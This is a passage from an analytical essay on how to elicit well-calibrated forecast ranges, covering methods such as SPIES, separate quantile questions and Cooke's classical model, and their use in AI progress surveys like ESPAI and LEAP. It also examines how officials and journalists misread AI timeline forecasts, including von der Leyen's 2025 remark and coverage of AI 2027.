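The bot team's good results on numerical questions are compatible with the poor coverage in other tests. Metaculus averages the distributions of up to ten bots to make the team's forecast, and averaging can make up for each bot's overconfidence, as it can with people. But adding bots helps only up to a point, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

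The contest also can't show whether the bots' ranges are calibrated, because a bot team whose ranges are too narrow can still beat professionals whose ranges are worse. Checking calibration would require Metaculus to publish how often outcomes fell inside each side's 80% ranges, and even then 21 questions would be too few to be conclusive.

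## Question designs that produce better-calibrated ranges

People give ranges that are too narrow, a problem psychologists have studied for more than fifty years. In a classic experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges that should have missed the correct answer 2% of the time. Of 1,000 correct answers, 426 fell outside the ranges.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the typical coverage of people's 90% ranges at about 50%. To test whether expertise helps, they asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised coverage, but they were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much, so experts and novices were about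 equally overconfident.

The same fault appears when experts answer questions from their own fields. Outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles of calibrated forecasts, but in the 6,761 forecasts that Nane and Cooke studied, they fell too often in the lowest and highest percentiles.

### Producing a range and judging one

People are much less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen asked people for ranges that would contain a quantity, such as the population of Spain, with 90% confidence. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, the same people then gave their ranges only about a 50% chance of containing the answer. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that given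 ranges contained the answer.

Juslin, Winman and Hansson later proposed as an explanation that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all such cases. Suppose someone remembers how much the best score rose in the first year of four AI benchmarks, and gives the lowest and highest rise as a range for a fifth. If the fifth benchmark is like the others, its rise is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five. It falls inside the range only if it ranks second, third or fourth, so the range has a 60% chance of containing it. Someone judging a ready-made range can instead work out what share of the remembered cases fall inside it, and that share is too high about as often as it is too low.

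Winman and colleagues developed a procedure in which the survey shows a range, the respondent states the probability that it contains the answer, and the survey widens or narrows the range until that probability matches the target. A respondent who gives "4 to 8 hours" a 60% chance would next see a wider range if the target were 80%. The resulting ranges were less overconfident than ranges people produced directly. But when the same people went back to producing ranges, they were as overconfident as before.

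### Asking for each bound separately

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80% range in 2004. The ordinary way is to ask for two numbers that the respondent is 80% sure the answer lies between. The alternative is to ask two questions:

- What number is so low that there is a 90% chance the answer is above it?
- What number is so high that there is a 90% chance the answer is below it?

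A survey can ask for an 80% range in one question, or ask for its 10% and 90% quantiles in two separate questions. Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence with separate questions. According to *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), they suggested that each extra question makes people look for more evidence. A blog post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote cites a comparison in which 80% ranges contained the answer 39% of the time with one question and 57% with two. A survey can also add a third question, for the value that the answer is equally likely to be above or below.

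The advantage of separate questions doesn't always appear. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to predict the high temperature a month ahead. Their 90% ranges contained the result 73.8% of the time with either kind of question. Separate questions gave ranges that were 10°F wider on average, but a few very wide answers account for much of the difference.

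ESPAI and LEAP already ask for three values one by one, so they probably get whatever benefit this design has.

### Letting experts state their own confidence

Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, left the confidence level to the expert. In their four-step format, the expert gives:

1. a realistic lower limit
2. a realistic upper limit
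3. a best guess
4. the probability that the limits contain the answer

The usual three-point format asks for the limits and best guess but fixes the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues asked three groups of 21, 24 and 34 experts to forecast rates of infectious disease or the size of marine invertebrate populations. Across the studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the answer 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3), which was considerably smaller than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared the formats, the four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true advantage could be large or close to nothing.

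Analysts can't directly compare ranges from experts who choose different confidence levels, so they usually stretch each side of a range in proportion to reach a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess for next year's best time horizon is 6 hours, with limits of 4 and 12 hours and 60% confidence. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives 3.3 to 14 hours. With a bell curve, the factor would be 1.52 instead of 1.33, which gives 3 to 15.1 hours. Proportional stretching therefore brings back some of the overconfidence that the question format was meant to remove.

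### Putting a probability on every part of the scale

Haran and colleagues designed Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), which divides the whole scale into bins. Respondents give each bin a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the bins were below 40°F, 40–49, 50–59 and so on up to 110 or above. The researchers then calculated a 90% range by starting with the most likely bin and adding neighbouring bins, using only part of the last one if necessary, until the total reached 90%.

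| Experiment | People | Coverage, ordinary 90% range | Coverage, SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 103 | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

SPIES ranges contained the true value more often because they were wider. In Pittsburgh they were 32°F wide on average, compared with 24°F for the ordinary ranges, and for the presidents they were 36 years wide, compared with 18. The midpoints of the SPIES ranges were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments.

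Haran and colleagues didn't report interval scores, but we can roughly estimate whether the extra width in Pittsburgh improved them. The extra width added about 8 points to the average score and turned 15% of the forecasts from misses into hits. Each miss adds 20 points per degree, so avoiding misses in 15% of forecasts lowers the average score by about 3 points for each degree of the average avoided miss. The wider ranges would therefore score better if the avoided misses averaged more than about 3°F.

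The presidents experiment also showed a training effect: ordinary ranges were 15.6 years wide when people gave them first and 20.8 years wide when they had answered eight SPIES questions beforehand. This was a better result than Winman and colleagues got with their procedure, though the ranges were still too narrow.

An AI survey could ask about next year's longest time horizon this way, with bins that double in size. Suppose a respondent answers:

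| Under 2 hours | 2–4 | 4–8 | 8–16 | 16–32 | Over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The 90% range is 2 to 32 hours. Analysts can also get an 80% range from the same answers by finding where the running total of probability passes 10% and 90%. If probability is spread evenly within each bin, that range is about 2.7 to 24 hours.

The choice of bins affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, people with 20 bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, and people with 10 larger bins to 4.2, so the ranges were narrower with 20 bins. The last bin matters most in a survey about AI, because respondents take a scale that stops at "over 32 hours" as a sign that anything much higher is far-fetched.

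LEAP's question about three scenarios for 2030 has a similar problem at the low end. Panellists divided their forecasts among slow, moderate and rapid progress, according to which scenario reality would match best. Critics pointed out that even the slow scenario included large advances, such as AI that could do half of all freelance software jobs that take under eight hours. Someone who expected hardly any progress had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. One of the researchers replied that the question wasn't meant to cover extreme outcomes.

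In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people chose repeatedly between values instead of stating estimates, and a computer program worked out the range consistent with their choices. Across four experiments, one of them on forecasting, this method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight ways of asking for values directly. It also gave more accurate best guesses, which SPIES did not.

### Training, feedback and prizes

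According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, plenty of practice with clear, immediate feedback reduces overconfidence, though such feedback is rare in ordinary life. Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who get it, since they find out the next day whether it rained. Researchers who forecast full automation for 2060 will get no feedback for decades, but they could practise on quantities that resolve within weeks, such as a new model's score on an existing benchmark. It is unclear whether that would improve their long-range forecasts.

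Prizes give people a reason to think hard, but a single prize for the best score rewards forecasters for reporting narrower ranges than they believe, even though the interval score is proper. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an 80% range for next year's time horizon is 3 to 9 hours, and the best interval score wins the only prize. If everyone is honest, they tie and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 3.1 to 8.9 hours instead, that forecaster wins alone whenever the outcome falls inside the narrower range, which is nearly 80% of the time. Paying everyone in proportion to their score avoids this problem.

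A prize for an accurate forecast about 2040 can't be awarded until 2040. To score forecasts sooner, LEAP asks panellists on some questions to predict the panel's later answers. This rewards them for predicting the panel's opinion, even if that opinion is wrong.

### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

The designs above try to improve each person's range. Roger Cooke's classical model instead tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*).

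The analyst first writes calibration questions, usually about ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the scale into four parts. If an expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into those parts 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares, p₁ to p₄ the expected ones and N the number of questions, the mismatch is

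2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

For a calibrated expert, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as theirs. It is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for a bad one.

Here are four invented experts who each answered ten questions about AI:

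| Expert | Answers in the four parts | Inside the 90% range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Omar | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Ruth | 0, 1, 6, 3 | 7 | 0.011 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sam | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0 |

Mei's mismatch is 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)), or 0.89, and a calibrated expert would have a mismatch of at least 0.89 about 83% of the time. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, and doubling it roughly corresponds to halving the width of the ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, but experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, here 0.05, get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to pool the experts' distributions.

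Omar and Ruth each had seven answers inside their 90% ranges, so a check of coverage alone would rate them equally, but Ruth's accuracy is about thirty times lower. Nine of Ruth's ten answers were above the median, the pattern most human forecasts of AI benchmarks have shown.

The test is also noisy. Moving one of Mei's ten answers into the lowest part would produce Omar's record and cut the accuracy from 0.83 to 0.31. Cooke says ten questions can identify only large differences between experts, and relies on experts differing that much.

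### Does weighting beat equal weights?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies that used the classical model, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions on subjects from ice sheets to food poisoning. About three quarters of the experts would fail a test of calibration at the 5% level.

Cooke and colleagues compared a weighted pool with an equally weighted one by setting the weights on about 80% of each study's questions and scoring both pools on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, so a study with ten questions had 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights. The weighted pool had the better combined score, accuracy times information, in 42 of the 49 studies.

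| | Weighted by performance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean statistical accuracy on held-out questions | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Width of ranges | Narrower | Wider |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so both pools were well calibrated. The equally weighted pool was slightly better calibrated, and the advantage of weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. The 42 out of 49 result is therefore a weaker argument for weighting than it appears if the main concern is that AI forecasts are overconfident.

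Critics doubt that good performance on a few questions shows lasting skill. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Bolger and Rowe argued that reliable measures of expertise are too hard to construct for weighting experts unequally to help much. The statistician K. J. Wilson suggested that differences between experts might come from chance influences on the day.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether some experts are consistently more accurate than others. For each study, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between people. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of the panels.

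The shuffling test is good evidence that people differ in their skill at giving ranges, but it doesn't show that ten questions are enough to find the skilled ones. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions the analysts used.

The result also depends partly on the score. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures of accuracy on 6,864 expert estimates. Performance weights did better on four of them but not on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), perhaps because it is insensitive to location bias. The comparison in the 49 studies, however, used the same kind of score that set the weights.

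Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every expert makes. In the ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that the choice of question explained 55% of the variation in where outcomes fell within experts' distributions, while the choice of expert explained less than 2%. The experts tended to miss on the same questions in the same direction, much as AI forecasters did with the MATH benchmark.

### Ranges also improve a panel's point forecast

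Cooke and colleagues' data are relevant to whether a panel should collect ranges when it wants only one number. One calibration question asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the true number was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the medians of their pooled distributions were close to 200 with either kind of weights.

Over 570 such forecasts, averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling their distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as doing so with performance weights. The experts had given ranges in every case, so the gain came from how the analysts combined the forecasts. These results don't show that giving a range improves anyone's own median.

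Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that errors in expert point forecasts have such fat tails that averaging more forecasts can make the result worse. "Never" answers cause the same problem in AI surveys, so a panel that collects only single numbers should at least take the median.

### Which designs have AI surveys used?

The experiments above used questions about temperatures, election dates, general knowledge, diseases, ecology and other fields, but none about AI progress. No published survey of AI researchers appears to have used SPIES, the four-step format or the classical model.

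The closest approach to performance weighting is to use superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in tournaments with mostly geopolitical questions. In the XPT tournament, their ranges did worse than the domain experts' on the AI questions. This weakly supports Cooke's rule that calibration questions should come from the field being forecast.

The classical model would be hard to add to a survey like ESPAI. Cooke and colleagues discourage sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty. They prefer interviews, or supervised meetings after which each expert answers alone. Ten extra questions would also lower the response rate. LEAP is a better candidate because its panellists answer questions every month, and some of those questions resolve quickly. After a year or two, the institute could calculate weights from answers it already has,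 as long as it chose questions that don't all depend on the same new models.

### Quartiles or 10% and 90% bounds

LEAP asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, while ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions ask for 10%, 50% and 90%. Quartiles are easier to explain because the range between the lower and upper quartiles should be as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes how Alpert and Raiffa asked for quartiles directly. People also seem to be better calibrated when giving quartiles. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were slightly too wide.

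Quartiles contain little information about the tails, where AI forecasts have often gone wrong. Analysts can fill in the tails by fitting a curve, but *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* reports that this works poorly. When the researchers removed one of an expert's quantiles and fitted a curve to the rest, neither of the two families of curves they tried could predict the missing quantile well.

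Quartiles also make overconfidence harder to detect than 80% ranges do. Suppose forecasters' ranges are two thirds as wide as they should be, and errors follow a bell curve. Their 50% ranges will contain 35% of outcomes and their 80% ranges 61%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 64 independent questions with the 50% ranges and about 31 with the 80% ranges.

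A survey could ask for all five quantiles (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%), but that takes longer, and LEAP's surveys are already long. If there is room for only three, 10%, 50% and 90% are better for AI arrival dates than 25%, 50% and 75%, because most of the disagreement is about how late the date could be.

### Showing a trend or a base rate first

LEAP gives panellists background and a recent value for each quantity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes using this information to forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. He checked how the institute had calculated the question's baseline of 0.27% for late 2024, looked at how other technologies had spread and settled on a doubling every year. Three doublings gave his forecast of 2.2% for 2027, and three more gave his forecast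 of 17.3% for 2030.

With the baseline, Mayland did not have to find a starting point. But if the right figure had been 0.5%, the same reasoning would have put the 2030 forecast near 32%. A shared baseline can also distort the widths of ranges, because people who start from the same number tend to give similar ranges. In earlier surveys, outdated baselines for work hours and AI company revenue probably lowered forecasts.

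A form could reduce this risk by asking for a first range, showing the trend and its date, and then letting respondents revise. Comparing the two answers would show how much the trend changed people's estimates. But this takes longer, and people may stick to their first answer.

Mayland also runs a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why. For driverless cars, the forecast could be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla switched on many existing cars at once, or too high if an accident led to a backlash. A survey can include this as one line before asking for each bound: "Suppose the result turned out far above your estimate. What would have happened?" In a similar, older experiment, people became less confident after considering evidence against their answers.

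A question's resolution rules can matter more to a forecast than any trend. LEAP's question about Millennium Prize Problems counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof published in 2026 therefore can't count before 2028, so the 2027 question would resolve as no even if AI had helped to solve a problem in time. For this reason, Mayland gave 2% for 2027. Panellists who considered only the mathematics were answering a different question, so scores for their ranges will partly measure how closely they read the rules.

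### Asking one person both ESPAI wordings

ESPAI asks each respondent either for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening or for its chance of happening by a given year, so no respondent sees that the two wordings produce conflicting answers. A survey could instead ask the same person for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and later for the chance by that year. If the answers conflicted, it could show the person both and ask which one to change.

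The main drawback of asking the same person several questions is that their later answers depend on their earlier ones. Someone who remembers writing "50% in 20 years" may copy it into the next question without thinking again. In Haran and colleagues' presidents experiment, the format people used first also changed the ranges they gave afterwards.

A survey can keep most of the benefits of both designs by randomising which wording comes first. Respondents' first answers would remain comparable with earlier ESPAI rounds, and their reconciled answers would show where they settle after seeing the contradiction. Similar reconciled dates in both groups would be evidence of a fairly stable belief. If the groups stayed 17 years apart, as the group averages for the two formats were in 2023, reconciliation would have failed, and it would be more honest to report the two wordings separately.

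### Letting respondents see their fitted curve

ESPAI respondents typed three numbers and never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to those numbers, as AI Impacts points out. A form that drew the curve immediately would let respondents catch a bad fit. It could also describe the curve in words: "Your answers imply almost no chance that this takes more than 150 years. Is that what you meant?"

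Respondents could then drag the curve or add a point. The form should use curves flexible enough to pass through all the stated points. It should also have a separate box for the chance that the milestone never happens, so that doubters don't have to enter a very late date instead.

The drawback of a default curve is that many respondents will accept whatever tail the software draws. Software can also limit the width of a forecast, as the Hypermind contest showed. A survey could test the default's effect by randomly assigning respondents one of two default shapes. If the final answers differ much between the two groups, the tails reflect the software's default.

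### Testing the formats on AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested different framings and ways of collecting answers in LEAP, according to one of the panel's researchers, but it doesn't appear to have published the results. Testing coverage will take many questions. If 300 experts answer one question, their ranges are all scored against the same outcome, so a surprising result makes every format look overconfident, and adding more experts doesn't help.

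A useful test would randomly assign panellists to answer with separate quantiles, the four-step format or SPIES, and have them forecast perhaps 50 quantities that resolve within a few months. The quantities should cover different subjects, such as chip shipments, company revenue, robotics and survey results, with only a few language benchmarks. Researchers could then compare each format's coverage, width and interval score on the same outcomes. For dates decades away, such a test can show which format people use best, but not whether their beliefs are right.

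## How officials, journalists and other readers interpret the ranges

Officials and journalists seldom see a whole forecast. They see one year in a speech, a headline or another paper's introduction, usually after somebody has shortened the forecast to fit. Most of the documented misreadings began with this shortening.

### "Next year" instead of 2050

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this "already next year", in 2026. In a longer extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, she uses this change to argue that the budget has to be able to respond fast, because nobody can tell where innovation will lead by the end of the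 next budget period.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used freedom of information rules to ask for the basis of the remark, and The National (2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied its sources. In an open letter that followed, reprinted in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), scientists identify the sources as statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and call them "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The council published the letter on 10 November 2025 with 73 signatures, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025).

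The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, scrutinise AI companies' marketing claims and seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). A week later, in *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) counted more than 200 signatures. They argue that the Commission's AI Continent plan, which predicts a leap in capabilities from the next generation of models, also contains such speculation. The Commission doesn't appear to have withdrawn the remark.

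The two dates in the speech probably came from very different kinds of forecast. The year 2050 is close to the medians in researchers' surveys from before the budget negotiations. The new date probably came from company heads, who had mostly given ranges of years. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive before January 2029. If the Commission relied on statements like these, it compared the first year of the earliest range with a median from a different group. Researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 in the 2016 ESPAI to 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 14 years, compared with 24 years in the speech.

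Some later reports changed the predicted event as well as the date. Von der Leyen had said "approach human reasoning", but MLex summarised this as AI reaching human-level reasoning, and the Lifeboat Foundation's headline changed it to human-level AI.

The scientists called the remark inaccurate and unscientific. Their complaint about its sources holds however AI develops. The remark's accuracy is harder to judge because there is no test for when AI would "approach human reasoning."

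A range would have supported the argument for a flexible budget better than "next year" did. The EU's next budget runs from 2028 to 2034. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies a chance of somewhat more than one in five that it arrives before that budget ends. That is high enough to justify keeping money in reserve, but not to justify planning as if HLMI were certain.

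### A most likely year read as a median

The scenario *AI 2027* had influential readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When it was published in April 2025, neither of its main forecasters had 2027 as their median year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024 but had since moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that the team had kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would be annoying.

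Many readers of AI 2027 missed the difference between a most likely year and a median. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030, with "lots of uncertainty".

Commentators took the move as a retraction. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that AGI wasn't coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt misled. But a median of 2030 leaves nearly half of the probability before 2030, so Kokotajlo's forecast still gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Marcus treated the old most likely year as a firm prediction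 and the new median as ruling out every earlier year. In an earlier post, he made the better point that events were very unlikely to unfold exactly as the scenario described, which is true of any scenario with so much detail.

Some officials had dismissed pessimistic predictions about AI before the medians moved. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025). He was arguing that no single model had raced ahead of its competitors, not discussing the dates in *AI 2027*. Nobody could have tested those dates yet, since the earliest median was 2028.

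The largest round of misreporting came after the group published a new model at the turn of the year. A syndicated story in the Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie wrote that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "rather than in 2027".

In reply, the AI Futures Project listed three errors that it had found in articles by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post:

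- Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027.
- Some compared the old most likely year with new medians, or with the model's output when every input was set to its median.
- Some presented the model's default settings as Kokotajlo's view, although they were Lifland's.

The group's record of its past forecasts allows a like-for-like comparison. It counts a bare year as the middle of that year.

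| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| TechCentral.ie's dates for autonomous coding | 2027 | early 2030s | about 5 years |

Both forecasters had moved their dates later, so the newspapers had the direction right. But the newspapers mixed up the two forecasters' dates, which made Kokotajlo's change look twice as large as it was. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

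The group took part of the blame, acknowledging that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year prominently. It changed the model's default settings to Kokotajlo's and published the different summaries side by side. The medians moved earlier again in 2026. By mid-year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%.

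The group's next title, *AI 2040*, could be misread in the same way. It is a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios explains, but someone who compares only the two titles could conclude that the group has moved its forecast 13 years later.

Detailed scenarios can also run too fast for a mathematical reason. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time. Suppose a writer does this for ten steps, always choosing the most likely length for each. If each step follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 3 months, its most likely length is 3 months, and the story takes 30 months. But the total of the ten steps has a most likely length of 57 months and a median of about 59. The total is longer because a step can overrun its most likely length by many months but can finish at most 3 months early, and over ten steps some long delays nearly always occur.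 The group's separate forecasts also pointed to 2027 as one of the most likely years, so its scenario may not have this problem, but a reader can't tell that from the story.

### One survey date out of two

The 2023 ESPAI gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116, and the paper's abstract includes both dates. AI Impacts checked which of them appeared in the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper. Of the seven articles that gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

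Seven papers are a small sample, but if a coin toss had decided which milestone to keep in each of the six papers that kept one, all six would have kept the same one only about 3% of the time. The papers dealt with subjects that an early date makes more pressing, such as catastrophic risk and interest rates.

A writer can have good reasons to prefer the earlier date. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi argued that if machines outperform people at every task in 2047, automating every job can't take until 2116. Zvi treated 2047 as the better guide to what researchers think and used 2116 only for comparisons with surveys that use similar wording. Zvi's readers can see that choice and disagree with it, but someone who reads only "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" doesn't know that there were two dates to choose from.

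Zvi recommended reporting the survey's median answer on human extinction as a range, 5% to 10% depending on how the question was worded. Writers could report dates the same way if they add that the two ends come from different questions and aren't the limits of what any one person believes.

The band on ESPAI's main chart could also mislead readers because it shows only the sampling error of the average curve. AI Impacts calls it "radically more narrow" than a band containing 95% of individual researchers' curves, which would cover almost the whole chart.

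AI Impacts gives no example of an author who confused the two bands, but an experiment from another field suggests that readers confuse them. In 2020 Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman showed people the results of an invented contest in which a special boulder slid further than an ordinary one. Some saw confidence intervals for the average distance, and others saw the much wider spread of individual slides. Those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the special boulder and overestimated how often it would win. Readers of an ESPAI chart could likewise mistake a precise estimate of researchers' average answer for broad agreement among them.

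### Percentages that aren't probabilities

In the first LEAP surveys, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the experts had been asked to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists in December 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

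Those are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and that 15% would choose it even if progress had been slower. If p is the expert's probability of rapid progress, the expected share of votes is

0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)

An answer of 23% then corresponds to a p of about 11%, half of what the institute first reported. The expected share is the best answer only under squared error, which the institute uses for this question. Under absolute error, this expert's best answer would be 15% for any p below one half.

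Few panellists are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster who took part later admitted misunderstanding the question. The published 23% therefore probably mixes predicted votes and ordinary probabilities in unknown proportions.

After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the wording throughout its paper and summary. It defended the question, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed judge, and that the panel's later vote supplies one. Its researchers said the error didn't affect the paper's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. One critic suggested asking experts first for their own probability and then for a forecast of the panel's vote, which would keep the forecasts scorable and also record what the experts believe.

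Readers can confuse other LEAP results in the same way. The median expert gave a 60% probability that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and 23% of experts predicted that AI would master the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. The first percentage is the probability a typical expert gave and the second is a share of experts, so a journalist who reports the second as "a 23% chance" changes its meaning.

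A summary can also mislead by leaving out what a forecast is about. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' baseline on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of them expected an early win for reasons largely unrelated to skill. The baseline dates from 2024, many questions are about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and the institute tests several systems every fortnight, so one may eventually win by luck.

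The full report included these caveats. The blog post said only that forecasters debated the significance of the result, without giving their reasons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in how people see them, but its main point is fair, because a date for AI beating a benchmark isn't a date for AI becoming the better forecaster in general. Ranges around the three medians wouldn't have solved this problem, because they would have described uncertainty about the same narrow event.

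### What experiments show about readers

Most studies of how people read ranges have used topics such as climate, weather and economic statistics. In 2015, Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory asked people which values inside a range they thought most likely. Some people treated every value as equally likely, and others assumed something like a bell curve, with the middle most likely. People who were better with numbers more often assumed a bell curve, and so did people who saw a best estimate alongside the range. A simple picture of the distribution made the answers more alike.

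AI arrival dates don't suit the assumption that a range is symmetric. Lifland's 80% range for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050, with a median of 2030. A reader who saw only the range and assumed it was symmetric would put the middle at 2038 or later. Giving the median corrects that error, but readers still need to know that the range extends much further after the median than before it.

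In a later study, Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's political views influenced which part of a range they considered most likely. Vague ranges allowed this the most. Someone who wants AI regulation soon could point to 2026 and an opponent to 2050, and both dates would be within the forecast range.

Forecasters sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will cause readers to trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 by adding uncertainty to figures such as the unemployment rate. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A verbal statement that the figure might be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more. But these figures described the present and had fairly narrow ranges, so readers may react differently to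 a forecast whose range spans half a century.

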